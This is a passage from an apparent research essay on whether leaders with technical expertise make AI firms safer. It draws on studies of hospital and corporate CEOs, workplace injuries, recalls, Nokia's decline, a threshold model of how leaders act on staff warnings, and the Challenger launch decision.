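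Chief executives' pay did follow them from one hospital to the next, and those who were doctors earned nearly £14,000 a year more than those without clinical training, so hospital boards evidently thought they were worth it. Janke and colleagues didn't compare clinical results under doctors with those under other managers, but if chief executives in general left no lasting mark, a medical background probably didn't matter much. English hospital chief executives also had little time or freedom to make a difference. The median chief executive stayed three years in a post, and had to meet government targets for finances and waiting times or risk dismissal. A founder who has run an AI firm for a decade has far more freedom to decide how to run it.

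Glenn's study suggests that experts may matter more as part of a team. In October 2012 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, began cutting payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. Readmissions fell at hospitals with and without doctors among their executives, but faster at those without. The difference disappeared when Glenn looked only at the chief executive.

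Glenn argues that a financial penalty changed doctors' behaviour less because they already gave more weight to patients and could improve care at lower cost. Managers without medical training acted much like those at for-profit hospitals, and responded once poor care cost money. On this account, a well-designed penalty can partly make up for leaders' lack of expertise. But hospitals can also lower readmissions by avoiding difficult patients, and Glenn cites earlier research that attributes around 40 percent of the fall in readmissions to this.

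Even the hospital evidence that favours doctors as leaders may overstate the safety benefit of having AI researchers lead AI companies. Medical training is largely about how patients come to harm and how to prevent it, so doctors have a lot of what other industries would call safety expertise. Someone who has spent a career making models more capable may have much less of that expertise.

### Generalists and injuries at work

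The largest body of evidence on chief executives and safety is about injuries at work. In *Leading safely*, Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025) used reports that American workplaces sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, between 2002 and 2011. They matched these reports to companies in the Standard & Poor's 1500 index, excluding banks and utilities. This gave 64,530 observations, each of one site (such as a factory or warehouse) in one year.

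OSHA's injury rate is

(injuries and illnesses ÷ hours worked) × 200,000.

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is the number of cases per hundred workers. A factory with 20 cases in 500,000 hours has a rate of 8, close to the sample average of 7.7.

Sites of companies with generalist chief executives had about one case fewer per hundred workers than other sites in the same industry and year, after adjustment for company size, debt, cash and similar factors. The gap equals 12.72 percent of the average rate, but it is smaller in other versions of the test. The main comparison counts a company with 200 warehouses 200 times. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each company's sites so that every company counted once, the gap was about 9 percent. When they reweighted the companies to make the two groups more alike, it was about 7 percent, whether they counted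 sites or companies. The lower figures are probably a better guide, because the reweighting removes some of the other differences between the two groups.

Zhang and colleagues propose that generalists reduce injuries in the following ways:

- They hire more steadily, so fewer workers are new to the job. Hiring at their companies was closer to what sales growth and profits would predict.
- They demand less of each worker. Production per employee was about 6 percent lower, and revenue per employee about 5 percent lower.
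- They have better information about what is going on in the company.

The evidence on workload is the most convincing, since tired and hurried people have more accidents. The evidence on information is weak because Zhang and colleagues measured information using share prices and accounting irregularities, which don't show whether a foreman's report of a broken guard rail reaches head office.

These explanations all concern staffing and pace, which a chief executive can influence without understanding the machinery.

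Companies that were already safe may prefer generalists, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at changes in the type of chief executive. When a generalist replaced a non-generalist, the injury rate fell by 1.08 cases per hundred workers relative to similar companies. The fall was 1.63 when they counted only departures unrelated to performance or misconduct, such as retirements and illnesses. When a non-generalist replaced a generalist, the rate rose by 0.85, but the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance when they counted only those unrelated departures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the departing generalists had left good safety policies behind.

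These tests rest on only 24 matched pairs of companies for changes to a generalist leader and 33 for changes away from one. A board that has decided to modernise its factories may choose a generalist to do it, and the new equipment could reduce injuries under any leader. Zhang and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such explanations.

Zhang and colleagues used Custódio and colleagues' score for the breadth of a person's career, and called anyone above the median for the year a generalist. The score doesn't take into account whether the person can do the company's technical work, so the study doesn't compare generalists with technical experts or show that technical experts are bad for safety.

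A chief executive's generalist score depends on the variety of their career, not on their technical knowledge. An accountant who joined a steel company at 22 and rose to run it without ever leaving would count as a non-generalist. A metallurgist who came to the same job after working for a steelmaker, a carmaker and an aircraft manufacturer, and running one of them, would count as a generalist, despite knowing far more about steel. Zhang and colleagues mention Elon Musk as a generalist whose rocket company, SpaceX, has faced scrutiny over its safety record, but his score does not depend on how well he understands rockets.

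The finding weakens one assumption of the theory of expert leadership without contradicting the theory itself. Goodall treats generalists as people who lack knowledge of the core work, and expects organisations to do worse under them. If many generalists are also technical experts, the finding and the theory are compatible. Finding out whether breadth or technical knowledge matters for injuries would take a study that scored the same chief executives on both.

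Custódio and colleagues found that firms led by generalists innovate more, and Zhang and colleagues found that such firms injure fewer people. A willingness to take risks in research therefore doesn't have to come with carelessness about people's safety.

Workplace injuries are only a limited guide to the dangers of AI. They are common, so a company finds out within a year or two whether its precautions work. They happen to the company's own employees, who can complain, strike or leave. A model that helps someone break into a computer network may harm people with no ties to the company, and there may be no earlier cases to learn from.

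### Car recalls and share prices

Recalls seem a more promising subject, because a chief executive who understands a product might prevent its defects. *How does CEO background affect stock market returns around product recall announcements?* (Martins and Pires) examines 2,576 recalls in the American car industry between January 2010 and June 2021. Share prices fell less after a recall if the chief executive was a "core specialist" or had been promoted from within the company.

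But the study measures how investors reacted, not how safe the cars were. Martins and Pires calculated abnormal returns, which are the difference between a share's actual return around the announcement and the return expected without the recall. Suppose two carmakers recall the same number of cars for the same brake fault, and one company's shares fall by 1 percent while the other's fall by 3 percent. Investors apparently expect the first company to handle the problem more cheaply, but both companies' drivers were in equal danger.

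The study also cannot show whether companies led by specialists have fewer recalls, because it only includes recalls. Even a count of recalls would be hard to interpret. A company may recall few cars because it builds them well or because it is slow to admit defects, and who sits on the board may influence how quickly it acts.

Severe recalls produced the opposite pattern, with share prices falling further when the chief executive was a core specialist. Martins and Pires attribute the larger drop to investors' surprise at such a failure from someone who knew the business. If they are right, investors treat technical expertise as a sign of safety, but these data can't confirm that it is one.

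An earlier paper on the same recalls, *Do CEO Characteristics Matter in Product Recalls?* (Martins and Pires, 2023), found that share prices held up better when the chief executive had a background in operations or marketing, was a woman, had been in office longer or also chaired the board. This is another reason not to credit technical knowledge too quickly. Experience with products and customers may matter more, as in Barker and Mueller's study of research budgets, or investors may simply trust chief executives they already know.

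### Pay, debt and pressure

If incentives matter more than knowledge, how a board pays its chief executive should affect safety whatever the executive's background. In *CEO stock option pay may increase product safety problems*, Wowak (2015) describes a study of 386 chief executives at companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. The larger the share of their pay that came as stock options over two years, the more likely their company was to recall a product the following year.

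Stock options let chief executives profit when the share price rises without losing money when it falls. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy 100,000 shares at $50 each. If the price rises to $70, the options are worth $2 million. If it falls to $30, they are worth nothing, whereas someone who had bought 100,000 shares at $50 would have lost $2 million. Wowak and two co-authors argue that options therefore make chief executives favour boldness over thoroughness, which leads to more mistakes in design and production.

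The link was strongest among chief executives who were new to the job and nearly absent among founders. Wowak suggests that founders care more about protecting the company they built than about a large payout. This may apply to AI firms still led by a founder, but it concerns motive rather than expertise, since a founder who knows nothing about the technology could feel just as protective.

A company's finances can also affect its safety. Zhang and colleagues cite Caskey and Ozel (2017), who found that pressure to meet earnings expectations can lead to heavier workloads and more injuries. They also cite Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), who found that a shortage of funds can compromise safety because equipment and training cost money. In that study, a typical difference in debt between companies was associated with a 5.6 percent difference in the injury rate.

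The breadth of the chief executive's career seems to matter most under this kind of strain. In the study of generalists, the association between a broader career and fewer injuries was more than twice as large where competition was strong as where it was weak, and about twice as large where money was tight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generalists can raise money more easily and worry less about losing their jobs, because they have more careers open to them. If so, generalists may do better partly because they are freer to resist pressure.

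Research on childhood disasters, described in the first section, found a similar pattern. *CEOs who experience natural disasters are more likely to lead safer workplaces*, by Magnan, Qiu and Wang, compares chief executives from the worst-hit tenth of childhood homes with all the others. Companies led by the first group had fewer injuries, a gap of about 24 percent on average, and the gap was wider where companies faced intense pressure to meet earnings targets and where unions were weak. These companies also invested more in health and safety and eased excessive workloads. Magnan and colleagues found no sign that these leaders were simply more averse to risk, and think that early hardship may have made them more concerned for other people.

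A leader's attitude to loss may also matter. In *Better safe than sorry*, Qian, Balaji and colleagues (2024) distinguish chief executives who focus on avoiding losses from those who focus on making gains. Using injury data for S&P 500 companies from 2002 to 2011, they found fewer injuries under those who focused on avoiding losses. They argue that chief executives who pursue gains impose heavier workloads, and found that this did more harm when companies had many opportunities for growth, as frontier AI firms have had for years.

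All of these influences reach the factory floor through other people. *New Research* (Tucker and Germain, 2017) describes a study of 54 organisations that surveyed employees, supervisors and senior managers. Chief executives affected injuries only indirectly. They influenced how much senior managers cared about safety, senior managers influenced supervisors, and supervisors influenced workers. As in Glenn's hospitals, much depended on the people around the chief executive.

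### Overconfidence and accidents

The case against technical leaders depends partly on overconfidence, but studies disagree on whether overconfident chief executives run less safe workplaces. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chen and co-authors (2023) linked overconfident chief executives to less safe workplaces, through heavier workloads and a weaker safety culture. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2021), in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, found that companies with overconfident chief executives had fewer industrial accidents between 1992 and 2015.

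Banerjee and colleagues argue that overconfident chief executives invest too much, which makes work safer as a side effect. For example, a chief executive who overestimates future demand may replace a 30-year-old boiler that a more sensible one would have kept for another ten years, and the new boiler is less likely to explode. The link between overconfidence and safety was strongest in states with weak labour laws and at companies short of money, where other chief executives would have cut investment. It weakened after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened boards' supervision of management and, according to earlier work by some of the same researchers, curbed overconfident chief executives' spending.

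Both findings could be true, since the studies measure different outcomes. New equipment may prevent explosions while heavier workloads cause more strained backs and crushed fingers. The studies also cover different periods, and Banerjee and colleagues use a measure of confidence based on stock options, which may partly reflect how chief executives are paid. Until someone tests both outcomes on the same companies, it isn't safe to assume that overconfident leaders are dangerous, or that overconfidence would be harmless at an AI firm. An AI firm that invests too much might buy better security, but it might also train a more dangerous model sooner.

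### Which figures can be compared

| Influence | Design | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor as chief executive (Goodall) | 300 chief executives of top-ranked US hospitals, compared once | Quality score | About 25% higher |
| New way of choosing chief executives (Muñoz and Otero) | Chilean hospitals before and after the reform | Deaths in hospital | About 8% fewer |
| Identity of the chief executive (Janke and colleagues) | 95 people followed between English hospitals | Deaths, infections, readmissions | No lasting effect |
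| Generalist chief executive (Zhang and colleagues) | US companies, 2002–2011 | Injuries at work | 12.7% fewer; about 7% after reweighting |
| Childhood disaster (Magnan and colleagues) | Over 500 US chief executives, 2002–2011 | Injuries at work | About 24% fewer |
| Focus on avoiding losses (Qian and colleagues) | S&P 500 companies, 2002–2011 | Injuries at work | Fewer |
| Less debt (Cohn and Wardlaw) | Companies with different levels of debt | Injuries at work | 5.6% fewer per standard deviation |
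| Earnings pressure (Caskey and Ozel) | Companies under more or less pressure | Injuries at work | More |
| Overconfidence (Chen and co-authors) | Companies by chief executive's confidence | Workplace safety | Worse |
| Overconfidence (Banerjee and colleagues) | US companies, 1992–2015 | Industrial accidents | Fewer |
| Pay in stock options (Wowak) | 386 US chief executives, 2004–2011 | Product recalls | More likely |
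| Core specialist as chief executive (Martins and Pires) | 2,576 US car recalls, 2010–2021 | Share price after a recall | Smaller fall, but larger after severe recalls |

The percentages in the last column aren't directly comparable. A 25 percent higher score on a hospital ranking doesn't mean 25 percent fewer deaths, and a smaller fall in a share price isn't a safety result.

The closest comparison is between a chief executive's general experience and a company's debt, because both have been studied against workplace injury rates and both results can be stated for a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how far companies typically lie from the average. Injury rates are 5.7 percent lower when the chief executive's score for general experience is one standard deviation higher, and 5.6 percent lower when debt is one standard deviation lower. The chief executive's career and the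 company's finances therefore seem to matter about equally, although neither study proves causation.

The figures for generalists and childhood disasters both come from government injury data for the same ten years, so they are roughly comparable. But the 24 percent figure compares an extreme tenth of chief executives with everyone else, while the 12.7 percent figure compares one half with the other. Extreme groups usually show larger gaps, so the true difference between the two influences is probably smaller than it looks.

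Only the car-recall studies and some of the hospital studies separate leaders by their knowledge of the organisation's core work. Those hospital studies measured a quality ranking, deaths and readmissions, while the recall studies measured share prices. The injury studies count harm to people directly, but nobody has yet sorted the chief executives in them by whether they could do the company's technical work.

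## Do leaders with technical expertise respond better to warnings from staff?

In a large firm, employees who work more closely with the product than the chief executive does usually discover dangerous faults. For a warning to change anything, an employee must decide to speak, and the leader must understand the warning, believe it and act on it.

Staff who want three more weeks to test whether a model could help someone break into computer networks may find it easier to approach a chief executive who has trained models, because they won't have to explain why the test matters. They may also find it harder, because a former researcher can expose flaws in their reasoning in front of colleagues. The clearest advantage of expertise is that it helps a leader understand the warning. A leader who knows the subject can ask which attacks the testers have tried, and may notice that a test described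 as "mostly finished" leaves out the difficult part.

Technical expertise could make a leader more or less likely to believe a warning, because an expert has more reason to trust a good tester but also more reason to trust their own judgement. Whether the leader then acts on the warning depends largely on money and authority, although an expert may see a cheaper precaution than a full delay, such as releasing the model with one feature switched off.

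A gain at one step can be lost at the next. Suppose a sound warning must pass four steps to change a decision, and each step succeeds 80 percent of the time. Then 41 percent of sound warnings change the decision (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a technical leader understands 95 percent of warnings but believes only 65 percent of the ones they understand, and the other two steps stay at 80 percent, the share is no higher, at 40 percent.

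### Filtered news at Nokia

Much of the case that expertise helps comes from the phone maker Nokia, which sold 49 percent of the world's smartphones in 2007 and 34 percent in 2010. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) tried to explain the decline using 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers and with outside experts. They compared the interviews with internal documents and published accounts.

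Nokia's leaders had fairly good specifications of Apple's iPhone about a year before its launch, and the chief executive raised Nokia's lack of a touch screen at every executive meeting. But the leaders misjudged their own company. Its main operating system, Symbian, was old and hard to work with, and the intended replacement, MeeGo, was years from completion.

Many middle managers at Nokia knew how bad the software was but kept quiet because they were afraid. The chairman, who had also been chief executive until 2006, had a reputation for shouting at people in front of their colleagues. An executive vice president once hit a table so hard that fruit flew off it. A manager who called a schedule impossible could lose responsibilities to someone who promised to meet it.

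The top managers were afraid too, but of competitors and shareholders. They demanded faster work and preferred people who said they could deliver it. This pressure led to more optimistic reports, which persuaded the managers that their demands were reasonable, so they kept up the pressure.

One middle manager at Nokia recalled a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart so that progress would look better to the executives. Another described a unit that expected to be late but said nothing, hoping another unit would admit a delay first. One top manager said that phones arrived a year or two late, but people always talked as if they were a month or two away. The executives therefore never began improvements that would have taken six months. When the N97, Nokia's answer to the iPhone, came out in 2009, one executive considered it a fiasco and another was surprised that anything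 was wrong.

Vuori and Huy argue that the leaders' weak grasp of software worsened the effects of fear. A middle manager told them that staff could embellish reports because the executives didn't understand the software. Another said that a competent person could tell how much work an unfinished phone still needed by trying it, but someone without a technical background couldn't. The top managers mostly agreed. One said that nobody in the top team had real software competence, and the chairman wrote that neither he nor the chief executive was a software expert.

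On this account, expertise helps even when staff are too frightened to speak, because the leader can inspect the product instead of relying on their reports. It may also lead staff to report more honestly, since they have little reason to move the data points on a chart if the leader will notice.

### How much would a software expert have helped?

Vuori and Huy compare Nokia's executives with Steve Jobs at Apple. Like them, Jobs worried about competitors and frightened his staff, but he knew the iPhone's technology well and spent part of every day for six months helping to refine its display. Vuori and Huy think his managers, however scared, couldn't have misled him about the technology. They add that his successor, Tim Cook, had less technical competence, which might help explain why Apple released an error-filled maps application in 2012.

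This comparison is speculative, and Vuori and Huy make it only in a footnote. Apple had also been building operating systems for decades. An executive who understood software would have seen Nokia's problem sooner but still needed years to fix it.

Some warnings did reach Nokia's leaders. The people building MeeGo told executives it would be at least six months late, and the executives told them to work faster. Top managers also sidelined a software leader who was known for confronting them directly. He had been at the company for over 15 years and had earned millions of euros there. The executives didn't need technical expertise to understand a six-month delay, but they seem to have treated people who reported problems as pessimists.

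Nokia's top managers also had a strong motive not to believe bad news. One said they believed Nokia could develop the software partly because the alternative, buying software from others and making only the hardware, was horrible. Another said people could understand intellectually that Symbian had no quick fix and still not accept it. A software expert would have been less likely to miss the problem, but could have been just as reluctant to face it, especially after helping to write Symbian.

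The interviews took place between 2012 and 2014, after Nokia had lost the contest, and interviewees may have preferred to say that people hid bad news out of fear rather than ambition, because fear is more sympathetic. Vuori and Huy tried to limit this problem by asking about specific events and comparing accounts from different levels of the company. They showed their explanation to 23 interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 people who had been managers at Nokia at the time. Only 37 replied, of whom 34 confirmed the main findings.

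One of the two doubters had held an important job in radio technology before 2007 and hadn't seen these problems there. Radio had been central to the industry before software took over, so perhaps reports were more honest in a field the leaders knew better. But this is one person's experience, and the pressure was probably lower before the iPhone.

Former employees also disagree in the comments under INSEAD Knowledge's *Who Killed Nokia?*, a summary of the study by Vuori and Huy. Some recognise the company it describes. Others remember managers who welcomed bad news if it came with good evidence, and blame Nokia's decline on its later alliance with Microsoft. One who had come from marketing thought Nokia had too many engineers in charge. The comments are anonymous, so they are much weaker evidence than the study's 76 interviews, but they suggest the culture varied across Nokia.

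Nokia's culture of fear didn't last. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) draws on 120 interviews and follows the company until 2013. A new board took over in 2012 and changed how it talked with the top managers, according to Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear*. The board asked for many possible strategies instead of one, and made managers look at data that contradicted their instincts. The managers began to say what they had kept to themselves, and in 2013 Nokia gave up smartphones.

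Vuori and Huy attribute the change to trust and better conversation rather than to technical knowledge. New people and new habits arrived together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. If Vuori and Huy are right, leaders can do a good deal to reduce silence among staff without learning to program.

None of these warnings concerned safety. Nokia's staff were hiding delays and poor software, and anyone who picked up an N97 could tell that it didn't work. But an AI model that can help someone break into a network may seem normal until a tester asks it to. An AI firm's chief executive could therefore use a new model every day and learn little about its dangers without the safety expertise to know what to look for.

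Vuori and Huy expect fear to matter less where leaders can easily observe progress, or where a mistake has immediate consequences, as on the flight deck of an aircraft. Fear might do more damage at an AI firm, because a false report in a software business can go unnoticed for months.

Nokia also shows how expertise can go out of date. Its leaders had run the world's most successful phone maker when phones differed mainly in their radio technology. Once software mattered more, they depended on what other people told them. A chief executive who last trained a model ten years ago may be in much the same position, and may not realise it.

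### Feeling like an expert

Leaders who consider themselves experts may listen less. Ottati, Price and colleagues tested this idea in six experiments in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* (2015). In one, according to Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, 50 online participants took either an easy general-knowledge quiz, meant to make them feel knowledgeable, or a difficult one, meant to make them feel ignorant.

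Other participants answered political questions. Some had to name the current president, and others Richard Nixon's first vice-president. They then rated how much they agreed with statements, including one about being open to other political viewpoints. Those made to feel like experts gave less open-minded answers.

Ottati and colleagues call this earned dogmatism. They argue that society allows experts to be dogmatic, so people who feel expert think they have earned the right to stop listening. In another experiment, participants judged whether a guest at an imagined party could fairly ignore other people's political opinions. They thought it more justified if the guest knew more than everyone else, whether the guest was the participant or someone called John.

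If employees share this view, a leader's expertise could discourage them from raising warnings. A junior tester may assume that a famous researcher has already thought of the problem and is entitled to dismiss it.

The experiments are weak evidence about how chief executives behave. The Psychologist's *Digest, December 2015* (2015) points out that each had only 30 to 60 participants. They also tested the effect of feeling like an expert rather than being one. Real experts have usually been wrong many times while learning their subject, which may make them more open-minded. And people who say they are less open to other opinions may still listen to a colleague who has found a fault.

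The effect may depend on how researchers make people feel like experts. Victor Ottati and three co-authors described their 2018 response to a paper by Calin-Jageman as a demonstration of the effect using "optimal manipulations", according to *Victor Camillo Ottati*, Loyola University Chicago's list of his publications. If the effect depends on using a particular kind of quiz, it may not tell us much about people who have felt like experts for decades.

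Feeling expert can also lead people to claim knowledge they don't have. In research described by The Psychologist, participants who had just taken an easy quiz on American geography were more likely to feel familiar with things that only sounded right. This mistake could be serious when a leader hears about a new kind of failure. Someone who has built systems for twenty years has a settled idea of how they go wrong, and may wrongly believe they have seen the problem before.

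A leader who feels ignorant may be easier to persuade. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020) reports this effect for advice from economists. But being receptive helps only if the adviser is right, and a leader without technical knowledge may accept a reassurance as easily as a warning. Nokia's executives listened readily to confident young managers who promised to fix the software, and discounted the older ones who said it would take longer.

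### Power and self-doubt

Chief executives have power whatever their background, and power seems to make people worse at taking advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies of this effect. In the first, professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how well they took advice. In the second, participants again reported their own power and completed an advice-taking task. In the last two, the researchers varied participants' power.

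See and colleagues found in all four of their studies that people with more power took less advice, and that greater confidence in their own judgement helped explain why. They also tested whether mood or a failure to see other people's point of view explained the results, and neither did. In the fourth study, the more powerful participants also made less accurate final judgements. The experiment had raised their confidence without giving them more knowledge, so they had no good reason to ignore the advice.

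Most people, even those without power, give too little weight to advice that conflicts with their own view. Tost and co-authors (2012) argue that power can lead people to discount even expert advice. If so, putting a respected safety researcher in charge of the tests won't guarantee that the chief executive listens.

This problem affects powerful leaders in general. It is a particular concern with technical leaders only if expertise makes them more confident without making them more accurate. An expert who overrules a tester is right to do so if the tester is mistaken. The danger is greater when the leader's confidence comes from expertise in AI capabilities and the warning is about safety.

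Too little confidence can also make leaders less open to hearing from staff. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, studied managers with low self-efficacy, meaning they doubted they could be as competent as their job required. Two studies, one of them in the field, supported the idea that such managers discourage suggestions from staff to protect their egos. A chief executive who can't follow the engineers might likewise avoid meetings where this would become obvious.

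That weakens the argument from overconfidence, but it isn't quite an argument for technical leaders, because Fast and colleagues measured confidence in doing a manager's job, not knowledge of technology. A scientist who has never managed more than five people may have more doubts about running a company than a career manager who knows nothing about the science.

The two sets of findings are compatible because they apply to different steps. An insecure leader may discourage employees from speaking up, while an overconfident one may listen and then ignore what they say. Employees also have to guess how their manager will react, and the research on this is mixed. Burris (2022) cites studies in which supervisors gave better ratings to staff who spoke up, and others that argue managers retaliate because they feel threatened.

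### When is a warning strong enough to justify a delay?

A simple model can show how knowledge, confidence and money combine at the last two steps. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are made up. Suppose a delay costs the firm a certain amount but removes the danger, while releasing a defective product would cost it a larger amount. A leader who cares only about the firm's money should delay if

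probability of a defect > cost of delay / loss the firm would bear.

If a three-week delay costs $20 million and a defect would cost the firm $100 million, the firm does better on average by going ahead when the chance of a defect is below 20 percent.

Suppose the leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a serious defect, and then receives a warning. The warning's likelihood ratio determines how much the leader should change this estimate. This ratio is how many times more likely staff are to send such a warning if there is a defect than if there isn't. An expert who sees that the evidence is serious might judge that staff would send this warning in 80 percent of cases with a defect and 20 percent of cases without one, which gives a ratio of 4.

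In a hypothetical set of 1,000 releases like this, 100 have a defect, and staff send the warning in 80 of them. Staff also send the warning in 180 of the 900 releases without a defect. Of the 260 releases with a warning, 80 have a defect, so the warning raises the expert's estimate of the chance that a release has a defect from 10 to 31 percent.

A novice finds it harder to tell a serious warning from routine caution, and might put the two figures at 60 and 40 percent, a ratio of 1.5. By the same method, 60 of the 420 releases with a warning would have a defect, so the novice's estimate of the chance of a defect rises only to 14 percent.

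An overconfident expert reads the warning as well as the first expert does, but trusts the design and so starts with a 2 percent estimate of the chance of a defect. Of 1,000 releases, this leader expects 20 to have defects, with warnings for 16 of them, and false alarms for 196 of the other 980. After a warning, the leader puts the chance of a defect at 16/212, or about 8 percent.

| Leader | Estimate before warning | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after warning | Threshold of 20% | Threshold of 40% |
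|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10% | 4 | 31% | Delays | Releases |
| Novice | 10% | 1.5 | 14% | Releases | Releases |
| Overconfident expert | 2% | 4 | 8% | Releases | Releases |

The overconfident expert understands the warning better than the novice but ends up less worried. To reach the 20 percent threshold, this leader would need a warning with a likelihood ratio of just over 12, about three times as strong. Better explanations from the testers wouldn't help much, because the leader already understands the warning, but an independent estimate of how often such designs fail might help.

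Expertise shouldn't always lead to more delays. Suppose leaders delay a release when their risk estimate exceeds 12 percent, and testers report a fault that an expert correctly recognises as harmless. The expert's estimate stays at 10 percent and the release goes ahead. A novice who can't tell this warning from a serious one raises their estimate to 14 percent in either case and delays both releases. Counting delays would make the novice look more careful, even though the expert would also have stopped the dangerous release and avoided the unnecessary delay.

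The model also shows why silence did so much harm at Nokia. If frightened managers report good progress whether or not there is a problem, their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Nokia's executives took such reports as good news. An expert could have discounted them, but would still have needed to get information another way, such as by trying the phone.

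Financial stakes can matter more than who is in charge. If a rival is about to release a similar product, a delay might cost $40 million instead of $20 million. The threshold would then rise to 40 percent, and none of the three leaders would delay, including the expert who understood and believed the warning. If the firm instead had to pay for $1 billion of harm to other people, and a delay still cost $20 million, the threshold would fall to 2 percent and all three would delay. With these numbers, the choice of leader affects the decision only when the threshold is between 8 and 31 percent.

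## What do disasters at engineering firms show about leaders who were engineers?

Three well-documented disasters happened under leaders with technical training: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and the implosion of the Titan submersible. Unlike Nokia's failure with smartphones, these involved decisions that put lives at risk. After a disaster, official investigators can question managers under oath and read their memos, so they can often establish who knew about a danger, when they knew and what they did next. Company statistics can't show this.

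### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which the company Morton Thiokol made. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings. At ignition the joint opened slightly, and at least one ring had to seal it within about 0.16 seconds. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to move. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's leading experts on the seals, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

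Four Thiokol managers made the company's final decision about the launch, and all had technical backgrounds. Jerry Mason ran the Utah operations, Calvin Wiggins the space division and Joe Kilminster the booster programme, while Robert Lund was vice president for engineering.

Thiokol's engineers had been worried for months, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. In August 1985 Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the rocket casings, recommended in a memo that flights stop until the company could squeeze the rings much more tightly into place. He got no formal reply. In October Boisjoly complained that other departments were treating urgent work on the seals as business as usual. He wrote that Kilminster had told the team to "nurse" each task through the system, even though it had too few people to do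 so.

On the afternoon before the launch, the engineers learned that the night would be exceptionally cold. They later expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. The coldest earlier launch had been a year before, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), and gas had got past the first ring in two joints, leaving soot that Boisjoly described as black as coal. The engineers recommended not launching if the rings were colder than 53°F. Lund agreed and presented the recommendation to NASA by teleconference that evening.

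The warning went to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters and was one of Thiokol's major customers. They knew the technology too. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, argued that the data didn't show temperature mattered. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under such a rule the shuttle might not fly until April. He didn't think the people in Utah had heard that last remark.

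Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of them, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Mason then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four managers decided without the engineers, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching.

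The managers gave technical reasons for their decision. The worst erosion they had seen on a ring in these joints was 0.038 inches deep, and rings had still sealed in tests with more than 0.120 inches missing, so they believed a ring could withstand about three times the worst erosion seen. They also argued that if the first ring moved too slowly, the second was already in position. Kilminster told the Rogers Commission that the erosion margin was the only new data they had considered during the break.

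Two members of the commission found serious flaws in this reasoning. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that if a ring burned a third of the way through on one flight, the damage could be worse on the next, so the margin meant little unless Thiokol knew how bad the erosion could get. Mason didn't know whether anyone had calculated a limit. The astronaut Sally Ride noted that NASA had classified the joint as having no backup, so the managers weren't supposed to count on the second ring. Thiokol had tested rings at 30°F, but in a fixed gap that didn't open the way the real joint did.

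The managers' training may have made the decision worse, because it helped them make a plausible argument for launching. Managers who knew nothing about seals would have had to rely on experts such as Boisjoly and Thompson, though they might have chosen NASA's experts instead.

The engineers' evidence was also incomplete. Boisjoly admitted he couldn't say at what temperature the rings would fail. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Lund pointed out that ten motors at temperatures in between had not leaked. Feynman replied that leaks were partly a matter of chance, so a seal that worked once at 60°F proved little, and that the engineers had given good physical reasons to expect trouble in the cold.

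Lund attributed his change of mind mostly to a switch in the burden of proof, not to the seals. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its rockets were ready to fly, but that night, he said, he found himself trying to prove that the rocket wouldn't work, and couldn't. Joseph Sutter, a commissioner who had led the design of Boeing's 747, asked why he hadn't told NASA that the decision was Thiokol's. Lund said he probably should have, but that he had great confidence in the people at NASA after working with them for so long.

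The burden of proof can matter more than expertise. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster. The rocket stays on the ground if its makers must first show that the risk is below 1 percent, but it takes off if engineers must show that the risk is above 50 percent to stop it. A better expert might raise the estimate to 20 percent, but this wouldn't change the decision under either rule. In the threshold model of warnings, NASA's reaction moved the threshold but barely changed the estimate.

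Lund's training was the same before and after the break, so it can't explain why he changed his mind. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that the managers had discussed the schedule during the break, and said that Hardy's remark had made little difference to him.

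The officials with the final say over the launch never learned of the argument. In July 1985, Mulloy had formally restricted launches because of the seals, and he had then waived the restriction for six flights in a row without their knowledge. He told the commission that the matter belonged at his level and that Thiokol had resolved it. General Donald Kutyna, another commissioner, said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. The launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had known.

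*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, argues that Marshall's engineers and managers had studied the joints and sincerely judged them safe. The commission's own evidence partly supports this, since testimony and letters from the time show that Marshall's project managers believed they had ample margin. If they were sincere, experts who knew the joint well misjudged it, which makes technical expertise look like a less reliable protection.

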